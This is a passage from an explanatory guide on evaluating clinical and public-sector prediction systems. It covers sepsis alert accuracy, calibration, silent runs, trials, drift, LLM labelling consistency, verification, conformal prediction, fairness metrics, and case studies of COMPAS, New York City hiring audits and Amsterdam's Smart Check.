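| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version is clearly better than the first, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% when it ran in the background on the same patients. Even so, Michigan could not simply copy Emory's cut-off score of 37, which would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but not the highest positive predictive value, largely because sepsis is rarer there.

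The last row of the table also changes what "60%" means. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. At Michigan this removed almost a third of the sepsis cases. The alert caught 60% of the remaining cases, which is about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

The results also call for caution because staff at all four systems could see the new alerts, and the study defined sepsis partly by their orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could help create the cases it seemed to predict. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version,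 while more than 100 organizations still used the first.

### Calibration

A model is **calibrated** if its predicted risks match how often patients actually deteriorate. Of every 100 patients given a 20% risk, about 20 should deteriorate. The AUC cannot detect poor calibration. If a software fault halved every risk score, the AUC would not change because the patients would stay in the same order. But a hospital that acts at a predicted risk of 10% would now miss a patient whose true risk was 18%, because the model would show 9%. A calibrated model can still be useless. A model that gave every patient on the invented wards a risk of 8% would match the overall rate exactly, but it would not help the nurses identify which patients were at higher risk.

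Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, examined the calibration of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Read as percentages, the scores had a calibration error of about five percentage points, in a population where only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. No cut-off, however high, produced flags that were right more than half the time. Staff can still use such scores to decide whom to check first, but they should not present them to patients as the chance of having sepsis.

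### Silent running

In a silent run, the system scores real patients as they arrive, but staff do not see the scores. Unlike a test on tidy archived data, this exposes the model to late laboratory results, missing measurements and failed data feeds. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how evaluators of an NHS chest X-ray system used a silent run to choose settings and prepare the system's safety case.

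In the Mass General Brigham study, the model ran silently on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. The overall AUC was 0.89 on the definition of sepsis used in training, and it ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three common definitions. Visits in which the patient went home from the emergency department inflate the overall AUC, because they made up 68% of the total and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75, which is the more relevant figure for a hospital that wants an alert for its wards.

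The way researchers count makes an even larger difference. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, where Epic's second version was running silently without local training. They scored the same model on the same stays in two ways:

| | One result per stay | Repeated results, hour by hour |
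|---|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The first method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay if it never did. This requires knowing how the stay ended, and it ignores false alarms earlier in the stays of patients who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tended to stay for only a few hours, which gave the model less time to raise a false alarm. The second method checks, at each hour, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. This is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to answer every alert.

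Many hospitals mute an alert for several hours after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis triggered the mute and blocked useful later alerts. Their results come from one health system and from Epic's general version of the model, which had not been tuned to local records. Other researchers found higher scores when they counted individual predictions. Dutta and colleagues, for example, reported an AUC of 0.84 over eight hours with a version trained on local records. The size of the gap may therefore be particular to Tufts, but a buyer should still ask which method was used to calculate any AUC in a brochure.

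A silent run cannot show whether the alert would help anyone. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise says that silently running software for reading tissue samples can test its accuracy and technical reliability but cannot directly establish savings in workload or reporting time. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers found no clear guidelines for silent runs and wide variation in methods.

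### Trials

To find out whether an alert benefits patients, researchers need to compare patients whose staff have the alert with similar patients whose staff do not. Random assignment is the best way to make the groups similar.

Lower death rates reported for sepsis alerts may not be caused by the alerts. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of death from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after staff began to receive alerts from Epic's model. But the study identified patients through billing codes, and staff who were watching for sepsis may have diagnosed more mild cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, describes a similar problem with TREWS, an alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. The reported 18.7% relative reduction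 in deaths comes from comparing patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours with those whose clinicians did not. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or when an infection is obvious, and either could affect survival. The review rates the study at serious risk of bias.

The evidence is stronger for CONCERN, an early warning system for patients in general. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the system uses the timing and frequency of nurses' assessments, rather than vital signs alone, because nurses check more often on patients who worry them. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or continue as usual. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death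 for every 250 admissions.

CONCERN's designers deliberately used clinicians' suspicion, the kind of signal that had inflated the accuracy of Epic's first model. A model that relies on this signal has a weak claim to detect sepsis before clinicians do, but passing one nurse's worry on to the whole team may save lives. Accuracy figures could not have shown whether it does. The trial tested the software together with the staff's response to it, so a hospital with fewer nurses, or nurses who record less, might not see the same benefit.

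Some hospitals are unwilling to withhold an alert from half their wards indefinitely. A stepped-wedge trial avoids this by eventually giving every ward the alert and randomizing when each one starts. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan for such a trial.

### Monitoring for drift

**Drift** is a change in a system's performance after testing, caused by changes in patients, treatments, equipment or record-keeping. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUC every week and detected no drift, but their study lasted less than six months.

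The hypothetical hospital promised to withdraw its claim if sensitivity over any three months fell below 70%. If its 800 true cases represent a year's admissions, three months will contain about 200, which gives a margin of error of six points either way. If the alert's true sensitivity is still 75%, there is about a 4% chance that any one quarter's result will fall below the limit. If it has dropped to 65%, there is about an 8% chance that the quarter's result will meet the 70% limit anyway. Waiting for more cases reduces both errors, but if the alert has worsened, patients are exposed to it for longer.

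Preventing deteriorations can also make an alert look less accurate, because the prevented cases are recorded as false alarms. Suppose doctors respond to the flags and prevent a quarter of the 600 deteriorations the alert had caught. The records now show 450 correct flags, 750 apparent false alarms and the same 200 misses. Measured sensitivity falls to 450 / 650, or 69%, and positive predictive value to 450 / 1,200, or 37.5%. Both are below the limits in the hospital's claim, so the claim would lapse.

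Wong and colleagues say there is no standard way to deal with changes in clinicians' behaviour after a model is launched. A hospital can at least track the treatments that follow a flag, and ask doctors to review some flagged patients who recovered. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review from July 2026, found little direct evidence on how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

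### When the same question gets different answers

The sepsis model gives the same score whenever it receives the same data, but a language model may give different answers to the same input, and small changes in the wording of its instructions can also change the answer. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) measured both effects on the kind of task that governments might use for policy analysis. The task was to sort 1,200 questions, put to the UK prime minister between 1997 and 2008, into 21 policy topics. The reference answers were labels that human coders had assigned for an academic project.

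Yorke used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in eight configurations. The default included descriptions of the topics, a coding rule and six worked examples. Of the other seven, one removed the examples, one removed both the examples and the rule, two had the model reason before giving the label, each in a different way, one added the historical period, one added the speaker's party, and one allowed a free-text answer. A sensible analyst might choose any of these configurations.

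Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3% across configurations, with no statistically significant differences, but the configurations gave differing labels to 24.3% of the questions. Configurations can have the same accuracy while being wrong about different questions. For example, when an MP asked for help for women facing domestic violence and cited a refuge in financial crisis, five configurations labelled the question as law and crime and three as social welfare.

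Some of the variation occurs even when the configuration stays the same. Yorke ran the default configuration five times at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. Pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average, and 5.42% of questions changed label at least once. The other configurations differed from the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels. Part of that gap may come from changes in the model, because the repeated runs took place five months later and Yorke had not fixed the model's version.

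An analyst might hope to solve the problem by trusting only the labels on which all eight configurations agree. The 1,199 questions with complete results show how far that works:

| Result across the eight configurations | Questions |
|---|---:|
| All give the human coders' label | 717 |
| Some give the human coders' label | 215 |
| All give the same label, but not the human coders' | 191 |
| None gives the human coders' label, and they disagree with one another | 76 |

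Agreement among the eight configurations is informative. The default configuration matched the human coders on 79.0% of the 908 questions where all eight agreed, but on only about 40% of the rest. On the other 191 unanimous questions, all eight chose a label that the coders had not, though the coders may be wrong in some of these cases. The configurations are not independent, because they use the same model and probably share many of its errors.

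Dropping the disputed questions is also an easy way to improve a reported result, since it raises the default's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. It also removes half of the questions about public lands, so the higher figure applies to a different and easier set. Anyone who reports the 79.0% should also disclose that it excludes almost a quarter of the cases.

Many organizations plan to send uncertain outputs to a person for review. Yorke simulated this with a rule that flagged any label with an extracted probability below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of labels, depending on the configuration. Under the default configuration, it flagged 36.0% of labels, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, so it caught many of the doubtful ones. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, almost the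 same as without any review. The probability may have come from a word in the reasoning instead of the final label, so this result reflects a fault in one procedure and doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. The fault is easy to overlook because an organization could still truthfully say that people reviewed every output flagged as uncertain.

The effect on the overall conclusions was smaller. The same five topics ranked highest in every configuration, but international affairs overtook government operations as the largest in three of them. A minister could therefore use the results to learn roughly what MPs ask about, but not to allocate staff by the exact shares.

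Yorke then examined 37 UK and EU policy documents and found most of the elements of such checks in them. A guide by six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, and the EU's AI Act requires tests of high-risk systems to ensure consistent performance. The documents largely let organizations choose their own measures and pass marks. In one UK testing framework's illustrative threshold, reviewers must find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The relevant passages set no common measure of agreement between runs, and none specifically addresses how leaving out disputed cases raises accuracy. Yorke proposes keeping a short record for each use that lists the version and configuration, the exclusions, the changes in individual labels and the review rule.

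The study covers one task and one ageing model, so its percentages may not apply to current systems. Yorke had complete labels for only eight of the 17 configurations in the original experiment, because the raw outputs were lost when a cloud environment closed. The review covers what the documents require, not whether anyone complies. A public body can still repeat the basic checks on its own task at little cost by rerunning a sample several times and trying a few reasonable changes to the prompt.

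### Two mathematical guarantees

Tests check only a sample of a system's behaviour. **Formal verification** is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range. A common property to prove is that small changes to an input never change the output.

Suppose a simple alert flags a patient whenever three times the breathing rate plus the heart rate exceeds 180. A patient with a breathing rate of 26 and a heart rate of 110 scores 188. If the monitors can be off by up to one breath and three heartbeats a minute, the lowest possible score is 3 × 25 + 107 = 182, so no error of that size can remove the flag. For a neural network, verification software calculates similar limits layer by layer or searches systematically for an error within the allowed range that would change the output. This becomes much harder as the network grows.

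This proof would be just as valid if the patient were healthy and the flag wrong. An alert that flagged everyone would pass any test of whether its outputs stay the same. Engineers can prove other useful properties, such as that a higher breathing rate never lowers a patient's score, but they cannot prove that flagged patients will deteriorate, because that depends on the patients as well as the program.

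**Conformal prediction** does make a promise about correct answers, but only on average. It replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. To achieve 90% with the ward alert, the hospital would proceed as follows:

1. Take 999 past patients whose records played no part in training.
2. Give each a misfit score, equal to one minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened.
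3. Arrange the misfit scores from lowest to highest and note the 900th.
4. For a new patient, include each outcome ("will deteriorate" or "will stay well") whose misfit score would be no higher than that.

If the new patient comes from the same population, their misfit score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions when ranked from lowest to highest with the other 999. The chance that it is no higher than the 900th is therefore at least 90%, however good or bad the model is. With a poor model, the guarantee still holds because more patients are given both outcomes, which is accurate but unhelpful. If the population drifts, the guarantee no longer holds, because new patients no longer resemble the 999.

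Coverage can also be 90% overall but lower for some patients, such as 92% for four-fifths of them and 82% for the rest (0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 82 = 90). On the invented wards, where 92% of patients stay well, a system that always answered "will stay well" would exceed the 90% target while being wrong about every patient who deteriorated. The hospital can prevent this by repeating the procedure with only past patients who deteriorated, which guarantees 90% coverage for that group. It would then need enough of these patients to set the cut-off, and nurses would probably see more answers that include both outcomes.

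## Testing whether outcomes are fair between groups

Nobody has yet tested the part of the hospital's claim that limits how far the alert's sensitivity may fall in any ethnic group. Suppose the hospital records two groups, A and B, and splits the results for its 10,000 past admissions by group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Admissions | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Deteriorations | 600 (7.5%) | 200 (10%) |
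| Deteriorations caught | 480 | 120 |
| False alarms | 450 | 150 |
| Share of admissions flagged | 11.6% | 13.5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 51.6% | 44.4% |

The alert detects 80% of the patients who deteriorate in Group A and 60% in Group B. The claim allows a group's sensitivity to be at most five percentage points below the overall 75%, but Group B's is 15 points below. The gap doesn't show in the overall figure because three-quarters of the patients who deteriorated were in Group A.

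Chance could produce some of the 20-point gap, since Group B had only 200 true cases, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The standard error of the difference combines the error in each group: √(0.8 × 0.2 / 600 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.8 points. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 28 points. The calculation cannot identify the cause, which might be that nurses measure Group B's vital signs less often, or that the illnesses common in Group B have early signs the alert does not use.

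### Four definitions of equal treatment

Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness. Most disputes involve these four:

- **Demographic parity** requires the system to flag the same share of each group. It protects groups from receiving an uneven share of a benefit or burden, whatever the reference answers show.
- **Equal opportunity** requires the same sensitivity in each group. It protects true cases, here the patients who need a doctor, against misses that fall mainly on one group.
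- **Equalized odds** requires the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate. It also protects non-cases, which matters most when a flag can lead to an investigation or a night in jail.
- **Calibration within groups** requires a given score to mean the same risk in each group. It protects people from decisions based on a score that overstates or understates risk for their group.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls demographic parity "statistical parity" and equalized odds "error rate balance". It also defines **predictive parity**, which requires the same positive predictive value in each group at a chosen cut-off. A calibrated score can fail this test if most flagged people in one group are just above the cut-off and most in the other are far above it.

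The alert clearly fails equal opportunity, and therefore equalized odds. It comes closer to demographic parity, flagging Group B slightly more often than Group A. Someone who compared only the flag rates might think Group B was getting extra attention, although the alert misses deteriorating patients in Group B at twice the rate it does in Group A. Checking calibration would require the risk scores. If 18% of Group A patients with a score of 20% deteriorated, but 28% of Group B patients with the same score did, nurses who relied on the score would underestimate the risk to Group B.

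### Why the definitions conflict

A system usually cannot satisfy all of these definitions when the groups have different **base rates**, meaning different shares of true cases, because the base rate affects the proportion of alerts that are correct. In a group of *N* patients with base rate *p*, the alert catches *N* × *p* × sensitivity true cases and raises *N* × (1 − *p*) × false positive rate false alarms.

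The positive predictive value (PPV) fixes the ratio between these two numbers. If half the flags are correct, there is one false alarm for each catch, and if a quarter are correct, there are three. In general, the ratio of false alarms to catches is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting this equal to the ratio of the two expressions above, and rearranging, gives the identity that Chouldechova uses:

> False positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

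If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity, only *p* / (1 − *p*) can differ on the right-hand side. Suppose engineers retrain the alert until it has a PPV of 50% and a sensitivity of 75% in both groups. In Group A it catches 450 of the 600 true cases and raises 450 false alarms among 7,400 non-cases, a false positive rate of 6.1%. In Group B it catches 150 of 200 true cases and raises 150 false alarms among 1,800 non-cases, a rate of 8.3%. Further engineering cannot close that gap while PPV and sensitivity stay at those levels in both groups.

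The hospital could equalize the false positive rates instead. If both groups had a false positive rate of 6.5% and a sensitivity of 75%, 48% of the flags in Group A would be correct and 56% in Group B. Demographic parity conflicts with accuracy, because an alert that made no mistakes would flag 7.5% of Group A and 10% of Group B. Equalized odds and predictive parity are compatible only in special cases, such as when the base rates are equal or the system raises no false alarms.

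This result does not make the present alert's 20-point gap in sensitivity unavoidable. The retrained alert has no such gap, and its flags are equally reliable in both groups. Its false positive rates are still 6.1% and 8.3%, the same as the present alert's, and a vendor could fairly say that closing the gap between those rates would make the alert worse in some other way.

On a hospital ward, where misses do the most harm, equal opportunity is the natural priority. The hospital could lower the cut-off for Group B until the alert caught 160 of the group's 200 deteriorating patients, matching Group A's 80%. Because the hospital has decided that one miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, it should accept up to 400 more false alarms to catch 40 more patients. The drawback is that two patients with the same score would then be treated differently because of their ethnicity. If missing measurements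 turned out to be the cause of Group B's lower catch rate, taking them would help the group without that drawback.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these definitions concerns COMPAS, a score made by Northpointe (now part of equivant) that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method behind the US news organization's 2016 investigation. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They treated scores of 5 to 10 as "higher risk" and checked whether each defendant had a new offence that led to a jail booking within two years.

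| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended, by this measure | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation of racial bias mainly on the third and fourth rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk rating.

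Northpointe analysed the same data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion. It relied on predictive parity, the last row of the table, and on "accuracy equity", meaning that the score ranks defendants about equally well in each group. ProPublica's own figures support both points. COMPAS correctly ranked the risk of two randomly chosen defendants 62.3% of the time when both were Black and 62.5% when both were White. An earlier Northpointe study found 67% and 69%.

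The two sides also argued about statistical technique. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denies that the reporters manipulated the data and explains that one model showed lower accuracy because it included people with less than two years of follow-up. But most of the disagreement does not depend on technique, because both sets of measurements can be right. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the identity implies that any score satisfying predictive parity will have some imbalance in its error rates between the groups.

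Most of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported follows from the difference in base rates once Northpointe's standard is met. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS had a PPV of 61.4% and a sensitivity of 62.6% among all defendants, including other ethnic groups. If it had achieved exactly those figures for both Black and White defendants, its false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%. If both groups had instead had the overall sensitivity and false positive rate, a higher-risk rating would have been right for 67% of the Black defendants who received it and 56% of the White defendants. A judge who treated the two ratings alike would then have been too harsh on the White defendants.

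The cut-off does not explain the dispute either. Chouldechova also found large differences in error rates at a higher cut-off than the one ProPublica used, which some critics thought was too low.

Whether the imbalance is unjust depends on what the court does with the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives defendants rated high-risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating added a year in custody, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about two and a half months longer there, on average, than their White counterparts. If the rating instead led to help with housing or drug treatment, Black defendants would receive more of that help at the same error rates.

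ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and sex. This is weaker evidence than the table, because it depends on the regression representing age and criminal history correctly, and the COMPAS formula is a trade secret. The table's exact percentages are also less certain than the algebra, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in how the reporters built the two-year datasets. Many later studies of fairness have reused those datasets.

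### Biased labels and small groups

In the COMPAS data, people count as reoffending if they were arrested and booked into jail. If officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will catch a larger share of the offences there, and part of the difference between 51% and 39% will reflect policing. ProPublica cites Canadian researchers who raised this possibility about another risk score. Every fairness definition that uses the reference answer is affected by errors in that answer, as the health-spending case showed.

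Errors in the records can make an alert look better or worse than it is, even within one table. Suppose doctors failed to send 50 seriously ill Group B patients to intensive care, the records count them as not seriously ill, and the alert had flagged 10 of them. Group B then had 250 true cases, of which the alert caught 130. Its sensitivity was 52%, worse than the 60% in the hospital's results. But 10 of its apparent false alarms were correct, so its PPV was 48%, better than the reported 44%. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it needs no reference answer, but it therefore cannot show whether the system flagged the right people.

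Small groups may have too few cases to measure the alert's sensitivity precisely. At the alert's overall sensitivity and deterioration rate, estimating a group's sensitivity to within five percentage points takes about 290 true cases of deterioration, or some 3,600 admissions. A small minority might take many years to reach that number. The hospital can combine several years of records or share results with other hospitals using the same version. If there are still too few cases, it should publish the wide interval and describe the group as untested. Otherwise, readers could mistake a report of no significant difference for evidence of equal performance.

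Dividing patients more finely, for instance by ethnicity, sex and age together, makes each group smaller and adds comparisons. If a system treats 20 groups identically and someone runs an independent test on each at the usual 95% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" gap. A hospital that finds one such gap should check it on new records before changing the alert.

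### What New York City's bias audits measure

Many US employers use software to score or screen job applicants. New York City's Local Law 144, one of the first laws to require statistical evidence of fairness, has required employers to comply with bias audit rules for some of these tools since July 2023. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, told the City Council that employers may not use a covered tool unless it has had a bias audit within one year of its use.

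An independent auditor calculates the share of applicants that the tool selects in each sex, in each racial or ethnic category, and in combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. A group's **impact ratio** is its share divided by the highest share of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

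The impact ratio is a version of demographic parity. The audit does not assess which applicants could have done the job, so it cannot show whether the tool rejects good applicants from one group more often than from another. The hospital alert would pass the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 11.6 / 13.5 = 0.86, while missing 40% of the Group B patients who deteriorate. Scoring above the median may also be a poor guide to who gets an interview if an employer interviews only the top 5%. The law does not cover age, disability or pregnancy.

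Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Other features of the audits make even the reassuring results hard to interpret:

- **Whose applicants:** An auditor may pool data from several employers, so an audit on one company's website may contain few or none of its own applicants.
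- **Test data:** Auditors may use data that do not come from real hiring if there is too little real data. This happened in 16% of reports, and some auditors generated applicants' scores at random.
- **Small groups:** Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.
- **Missing group data:** In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

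Missing answers can greatly change the result. Suppose 20 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, it selected 40 of 120 women and their impact ratio is 0.67. If all 20 were women whom it advanced, the ratio is 1. Gerchick and colleagues used this method on the published audits and found that 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%, which still makes a published ratio just above 0.8 weak evidence.

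Many tools never get an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that New York City's law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. The law doesn't cover a tool if the recruiter weighs its score equally with an interview, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the other companies may be breaking the law, but we can't tell how many from this figure, because a company without an audit may have no covered tool.

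Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper describes a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller of the department's work up to June 2025. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When the staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

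The department now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to expect more aggressive investigations and to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, and more accurate ones, but they will still measure only selection rates unless the city changes what the law requires.

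### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its own system, Smart Check, far more thoroughly than New York requires employers to test theirs. The model was designed to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. An investigator can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher proportion of faulty applications and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

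Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the fullest account of the tests. The journalists could not lawfully see individual records, so they sent their analyses to the city, whose staff ran them and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, though the overall findings held.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. It had 15 inputs, including applicants' assets and previous benefits, and applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The inputs did not include sex, nationality or age. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the developers also left out likely proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past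 investigations, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

The results for the original model depended heavily on the definition of fairness:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

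The model looks biased against Dutch applicants in the second row and against non-Dutch applicants in the other three. The city chose the third row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse. But among applicants who had done nothing to warrant investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be investigated than Dutch applicants. The city's measure shows a smaller gap because it divides needless investigations by everyone in the group, including people who did need investigating, and those people made up a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants in the data.

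The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts checked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few organizations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals, whom they wrongly flagged more often.

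To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. Among applications that had not needed it, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and faulty applications. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

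The correction also substantially widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, as expected from the arithmetic. It increased the disparity for full-time parents, whom the original model had already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. The city had not tested for bias against parents, so its own results did not show this.

In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the biases reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It led to more investigations than before, and its flags were correct about as often as the caseworkers' had been.

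One fairly clear cause of the extra investigations is that the cut-off suited the training data, where more than half of the cases had needed investigation, but was too low for live applications, since caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary use. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the cut-off, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed to the reversal. With 800 men and 800 women, the 95% interval for the difference would include zero if the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, but not if it wrongly flagged 30% and 36.6%, even though the women's rate is 22% higher in both cases.

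The pilot could not show whether the model was fairer than the caseworkers, because the model had replaced them in the initial screening and left no current caseworker decisions to compare. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. But the team could not rule out that the model was discriminating, and in November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

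The Algorithm Register could give readers a different impression. In its *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, the city lists Smart Check as out of use but still says that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and chooses cases better than staff. Those claims rest on the tests before the pilot, and the entry does not include the pilot's results. Readers of any published fairness claim need to know whether the system was tested before or after people began to use it.

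### Whether the system should exist

Some critics objected to Smart Check before there were any results. The city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 people that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The developers dropped some inputs, including age, in response to the council's comments, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, doubted that officials could legitimately use data about past behaviour to judge what people would do. He also warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes.

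More testing could address the warning about subgroups, at least where the subgroups are large enough, but not the objection about proportionality. All the definitions of fairness compare one group with another, so a system that wrongly investigated 40% of every group would meet the city's standard.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, replies that stopping it was also a choice, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Their argument is strong against treating the old process as a safe default, but weaker as a defence of Smart Check, which in the pilot was no better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications and sent more people to investigators. Council member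 Anke van der Vliet says the council, too, had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

The comparison between model and caseworkers also leaves out other options, such as investigating fewer people or simplifying the rules that applicants get wrong. De Zwart suggests building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It would need fairness tests too, but with different priorities. A false positive might lead to an unnecessary letter, while a miss could leave a family without money it is owed, so the city would have good reason to prioritize equal sensitivity.

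## What explanation methods report, and how to check them

Amsterdam's developers could see how each input affected a Smart Check score because they had chosen a model that people can read. The hospital can't do that with its alert. A separate program produces the explanation beside a patient's flag, which names her breathing rate. To check that explanation, the hospital first needs to know what such programs calculate.

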